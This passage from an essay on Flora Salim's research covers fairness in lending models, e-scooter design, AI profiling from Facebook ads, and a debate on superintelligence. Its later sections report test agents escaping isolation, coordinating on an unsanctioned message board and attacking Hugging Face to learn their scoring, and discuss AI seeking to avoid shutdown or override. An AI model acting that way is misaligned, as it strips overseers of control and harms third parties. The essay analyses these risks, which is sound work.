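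For white applicants, the range of scores left to a lottery grew from 25 points to between 42.5 and 67.5, depending on the curve. The researchers also count two people as similar only if they are the same race, so a white and a black applicant with otherwise identical records can still get different odds.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Sokol, Chan and Salim also worked with Meelis Kull of the University of Tartu on a kind of unfairness that arises before anyone sets a cut-off. Two models can be equally accurate and still reject different people. If a bank chose between them arbitrarily, an applicant rejected by one could fairly ask to be assessed by the other. In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022) call a model fair to a person in this sense only if every equally accurate model of the same type gives that person the same decision. A journal published the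 paper in 2024.

To see how often models disagree in practice, the researchers used models that other people had uploaded to OpenML, a public repository. These covered two sets of credit records and Adult, a standard set of census records. The most accurate models mostly agreed. Among less accurate ones, the share of people whose result depended on the choice of model peaked at 40% to 90%. Those peaks exaggerate the practical problem, since a bank would rarely choose such a model when it had a better one, and comparing more models can only raise the share. But a bank might reasonably ignore a tiny difference in accuracy. When the researchers did so, by rounding accuracy to two decimal places instead of requiring an exact match, the peak for Adult rose from 25% to 50%.

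One solution is to give each person the most favourable decision that any of the equally accurate models offers. This reduced accuracy in most of the tests, by up to 15%. If the models were flexible enough, it would approve everybody, since some model would favour each applicant. Sokol and colleagues suggest restricting which models qualify, using criteria that suit the data and the social setting.

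### E-scooters and the people around them

Salim's most recent work on fairness in transport concerns people affected by an app they may never use. It uses value sensitive design, a method in which designers find out what matters to everyone a technology affects and then design the technology around it. In *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services*, Kegalle, Salim and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for services tied to a place, such as hire scooters and short-term rentals. They added three guidelines: work out who shares the space, ask people about local conditions, and apply the same values to the app and the physical surroundings.

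They tried the first two in Melbourne. Most scooter trips over three months started and ended within 10 metres of a footpath, so the researchers gave priority to pedestrians and cyclists. However, the records contained only the start and end points of each trip, not the route, and nearly everything in a city centre is close to a footpath.

The interviews are more informative. Kegalle and colleagues spoke to six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company. A pedestrian described scooters lying across the path at night. Cyclists couldn't tell when riders were about to turn, because taking a hand off the handlebar to signal makes a scooter unstable. One rider's scooter shut down without explanation when it entered a banned zone. The proposed remedies include turn indicators, clearer warnings about restricted zones, and prompts in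 the app to use marked parking. The researchers haven't built or tested any of them. All six pedestrians were under 35, although older and disabled people probably suffer most from a blocked footpath.

### What advertisements reveal about people

Salim is the last author of *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI can infer about people from the ads they see. The lead author was Baiyu Chen of UNSW. The study used 435,314 ads shown to 891 people between 2021 and 2023. The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, an ADM+S project whose volunteers install a browser plugin that records their Facebook ads. In 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped advertisers from targeting people by political belief and other sensitive traits. But Meta's software still determines who sees each ad, and the results may reflect the same traits. A coupon finder or ad blocker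 with permission to read web pages could collect the ads without the user noticing.

The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, describe each ad. The model then guessed the person's traits from each browsing session and combined its notes from all the sessions into a profile. The table compares its accuracy with that of two simple guessing rules. The first, which the researchers used, always gives the most common answer in Australia. The second, calculated from the paper's participant figures, always gives the most common answer among the volunteers.

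| Trait | Gemini | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75–76% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Education (three levels) | 44–45% | 22% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40–42% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The model could clearly infer something about age and gender from the ads. Its age guesses were less than one bracket out on average. For party preference, it did only slightly better than guessing Labor for everyone, which would have scored 37%. Chen and colleagues call this result "dramatically better than the baselines", but that is mostly because only about 3% of the volunteers supported the Liberal–National Coalition. The gain over guessing the most common answer was just as small for education, and for income the model did worse than that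 guess.

The study makes a stronger case that this profiling has become cheap. Six people guessed the same traits from the ads in 100 sessions. The best models matched them on gender and beat them on education and employment, and the researchers estimated that using AI cost 223 times less. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the people saw only images while the models read prepared descriptions. Newer models would probably do better.

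### What remains for law and institutions

Meta's rule applies to its advertisers but not to a browser extension that later reads the ads. Chen and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover what others can infer from the content people see. Using a fairness formula also requires someone to choose which groups to protect and which errors matter most, and whether a lender may set different cut-offs by race is a legal question. A score could satisfy equalised odds perfectly and still be one that a court should not use to decide whether someone goes free.

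Regulators often respond by requiring an explanation or a human who reviews the decision. Jake Goldenfein of the University of Melbourne leads an ADM+S project on the weaknesses of both, with Salim and Henman among its investigators. According to ADM+S's summary of the project, explanations sometimes tell people little they can use, and human reviewers can end up approving decisions without properly checking them, which draws attention away from whoever is responsible. Salim's work on counterfactuals also faces the problem of unhelpful explanations, because learning that a higher income would have changed the result is little help to someone whose income the agency recorded wrongly.

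Such a person needs the records and a way to challenge the decision. Henman leads a project with lawyers who help people dispute decisions by Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency. When the lawyers request a client's file, they receive a PDF of hundreds of pages, full of internal acronyms and screenshots, which they call "the brick". The team is designing software to extract the case history, so the lawyers can see how Centrelink reached its decision and spend more time on the legal argument.

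## Public views on trustworthy AI and superintelligence

Most of Salim's work on trustworthy AI concerns software that people already use, but her fullest public statement about risk is about systems that nobody has yet built. In *What is AI superintelligence?*, Salim (2024) asked readers of The Conversation to consider whether AI more capable than humans could destroy humanity, and whether it was almost here. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recently said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with him, had raised a billion dollars for a new company to build a safe version.

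### The 2024 article

Salim began with a scale developed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google. It has six levels of performance and separates narrow systems, which do a small range of tasks, from general ones, which do many and can learn new skills. The table gives Salim's examples. The percentages compare a system with adults skilled at the task.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
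|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Follows fixed rules, or passes the work to people | Calculator | Amazon's Mechanical Turk |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | – | ChatGPT |
| Competent | As good as 50% | – | None in 2024 |
| Expert | As good as 90% | – | None in 2024 |
| Virtuoso | As good as 99% | Deep Blue (chess) | None in 2024 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None in 2024 |

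General superintelligence would fill the bottom right cell, but in 2024 the best chatbots were only at the second level. Salim acknowledged that a rating depends on the test. The image generator DALL-E might count as a virtuoso because it makes pictures that 99% of people couldn't draw, or as emerging because it drew mutant hands that no human artist would.

Salim then cited Apple researchers' finding that many language models, including OpenAI's then-latest model, o1, had significant trouble with genuine mathematical reasoning. Their answers looked more like sophisticated pattern-matching. She took this as a sign that superintelligence was less imminent than many people suggested.

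A shortage of human writing might also limit further progress in chatbots, which had improved largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more of it. Salim added that synthetic data and more efficient training might help.

Her last reason was that superintelligence would need to be open-ended, an idea she took from another recent paper. An open-ended system keeps producing things that people find new and can learn from. A stream of random numbers doesn't qualify, because people learn nothing from it. Developers had not trained foundation models to work this way, and existing open-ended systems were narrow. Salim concluded that superintelligence would need a new type of model.

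Salim wrote that if the recent pace of progress continued, superintelligence might arrive within the few thousand days Altman had suggested, which she took to mean a decade or so.

Salim saw no short-term need to worry about AI taking over the world. People who use AI as a kind of consultant, for example to summarise documents, might trust it too much. More capable systems might lead to one-sided emotional attachments, mass job losses and a society-wide loss of purpose. Even fully autonomous superintelligence would not necessarily act against human interests, because "autonomy and control can go hand in hand". She believed that safe superintelligence was feasible but would take complex work across several disciplines. She didn't explain how people would keep control of it.

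### The House of Lords debate

Salim says that the UK House of Lords discussed and cited her article in a debate on 29 January 2026. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026) doesn't support this, since no speaker named her or the article. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, used the same levels as Salim and also put AlphaFold at the superhuman level and general AI at "emerging". But he credited the scale to Google DeepMind's paper, and he could have taken both ratings from it.

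The briefing papers don't contain the missing citation either. The House of Lords Library's briefing for an earlier debate on AI safety, on 8 January, doesn't list Salim in its references. Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026) lists Library briefings for other business in the week of 26 January but none for this debate. Another organisation may have sent peers a briefing that cited her, but the public record doesn't show one.

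Tarassenko drew a more urgent conclusion from the scale than Salim had. He thought the next generation of leading models would probably reach the "competent" level, and he wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI before then. The consultation would consider whether to force companies to give the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to their models. The institute relied on voluntary agreements.

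### The case for a moratorium

Lord Hunt called a debate on whether the government would seek an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He argued that companies were racing because each feared its rivals, so none would slow down alone. He pointed out that countries had agreed to a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and a ban on chemical weapons in the 1990s, when relations between them were no easier. He also cited the committee under Baroness Warnock, which set a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before it was needed, when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt wrote that useful applications could still flourish if regulation covered only the most powerful models.

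Lord Strasburger said people might lose control of an AI system if it could improve its own design and build better successors too quickly for them to intervene. It might also learn that money, influence and protection from being shut down help with almost any goal, and start to seek them. He argued that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation. On this view, the case for a moratorium doesn't depend on superintelligence being likely to arrive soon.

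Lord Clement-Jones came closest to contradicting Salim directly. The UK mostly regulates AI where people use it, through the regulators for sectors such as health and finance. He said this would fail with a system more intelligent than the regulator, and that nobody yet had a method for controlling one. A former UK defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, has compared the scale of the threat to that of nuclear war.

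The campaign group ControlAI has since turned the proposal into a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

### The case that it is distant or the wrong focus

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, thinks superintelligence is a long way off. As Tarassenko summarised his view, language is only a small part of intelligence and the real world is complex and messy, so nobody will reach superintelligence by building on language models. This is a stronger version of Salim's argument, because in LeCun's view more data would not solve the problem.

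Others accept that AI is advancing fast but think superintelligence distracts from more useful work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They called society's resilience the most neglected defence. Lord Stevenson made a similar practical point in the House of Lords, saying that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was already struggling with its duties under the existing online safety law. He opposed any attempt to suppress superintelligence.

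Several peers who took the danger seriously still rejected a moratorium. Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear bomb, so a one-sided halt would let countries like North Korea take the lead. That is doubtful at present, because the leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware, which is hard to hide. His objection would be stronger if the cost fell sharply. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended the existing approach to regulation and did not commit to a moratorium.

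### How near it is

Salim and the supporters of a moratorium differ less over when superintelligence might arrive than over how early to prepare for it. She thought it possible in about a decade if progress continued, while Clement-Jones said that many experts expected it in five to ten years. In another exchange in the Lords, published by Westminster Brief, a minister said some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Salim could fairly say that there was no need to worry in the short term, since no AI has taken over the world two years later. Hunt could reply that a treaty may take most of a decade to negotiate.

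Several of her reasons for expecting slow progress no longer hold up well, especially the one about mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, an analyst writing as djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The Apple researchers may have been right about the models of 2024, but their finding is no longer evidence of how far away superintelligence is.

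The "emerging" rating is probably out of date too. A system that solves research problems is far better at mathematics than an unskilled adult, although the scale for general AI covers a wide range of tasks and the models may still be poor at some. A shortage of human writing, which Salim had raised only as a possibility, has not stopped progress either. According to Parallel Parliament, Tarassenko told the Lords on 3 February 2026 that the second International AI Safety Report had found general-purpose AI improving faster than anticipated.

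Her point about open-endedness has held up better. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The resulting proofs are new and mathematicians can learn from them, but people chose the questions, whereas a fully open-ended system would keep finding worthwhile questions of its own.

An AI may not need this ability to be dangerous. At a UN meeting, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, named three conditions for serious risk: the system has a goal that people did not intend, enough capability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). A system could meet all three without producing an original idea.

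### Whether control survives autonomy

An aircraft autopilot is a simple example of what Salim seems to have in mind. It flies most of the route, and the pilot can take over at any time. This works partly because the autopilot has few possible actions and never tries to get around the pilot's control. An AI agent that makes its own plans may try to avoid being overridden if the override would keep it from reaching its goal.

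In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of their hacking skills had escaped their secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists this among several incidents that year. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

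This is good evidence that a developer can lose control of an autonomous AI system even after trying to keep it. All three of Bengio's conditions were present. Only months earlier, the Library briefing had recorded that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. That assessment now looks too reassuring, at least about keeping agents inside a test.

But Salim claimed only that autonomy and control *can* go together, and one failed test environment can't refute that, because other designs may work. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task, so their skill at it was no surprise, and METR's account of their motive doesn't suggest that they wanted power for its own sake. Salim's belief that people could control a superintelligence is harder to defend. If a leading company couldn't contain these much less capable agents, that belief needs an argument, and the article doesn't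 give one.

People can also lose control of an AI system that is not disobeying them. Millar reports that Google's Gemini models hacked three companies' systems in May 2026 without knowing it. An off switch is of limited use in such a case because someone must first notice the problem. An MP who proposed a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI after the Hugging Face attack conceded in PoliticsHome that it had limits.

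The companies' leaders have become more cautious. Millar writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development because AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Altman, whose timetable prompted Salim's article, endorsed the call.

### Robust AI in transport and defence

Salim has not publicly revised her view of superintelligence since 2024. Her comments on trustworthy AI concern more ordinary failures. She told NSSN in November 2024 that trustworthy and responsible AI was a "multidisciplinary and sociotechnical effort", meaning it depends on people and institutions as well as software. Her CRUISE Lab includes fairness, explainability and mechanistic interpretability under trustworthy AI. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, which could help people notice an unintended goal before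 the model acts on it.

On transport, Salim mostly talks about robustness. In her undated Women in Transport profile, *Professor Flora Salim*, she says a travel model built in 2018 or 2019 won't necessarily work now that many people no longer commute five days a week. Floods and heatwaves also cause conditions that planners can't predict from past assumptions. She considers it critical that models keep working in unprecedented events. Within five years, she would like people to be trained to recognise robust AI and use it responsibly.

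Her defence project relates more directly to the question of control. According to Templeton, its self-updating models are meant for situations where people must decide quickly. The Library briefing describes a passive loss of control, in which an AI's decisions become too fast or too opaque for people to oversee properly, or people trust them too much. This can happen without superintelligence. Over-trust was the first risk Salim named in 2024.
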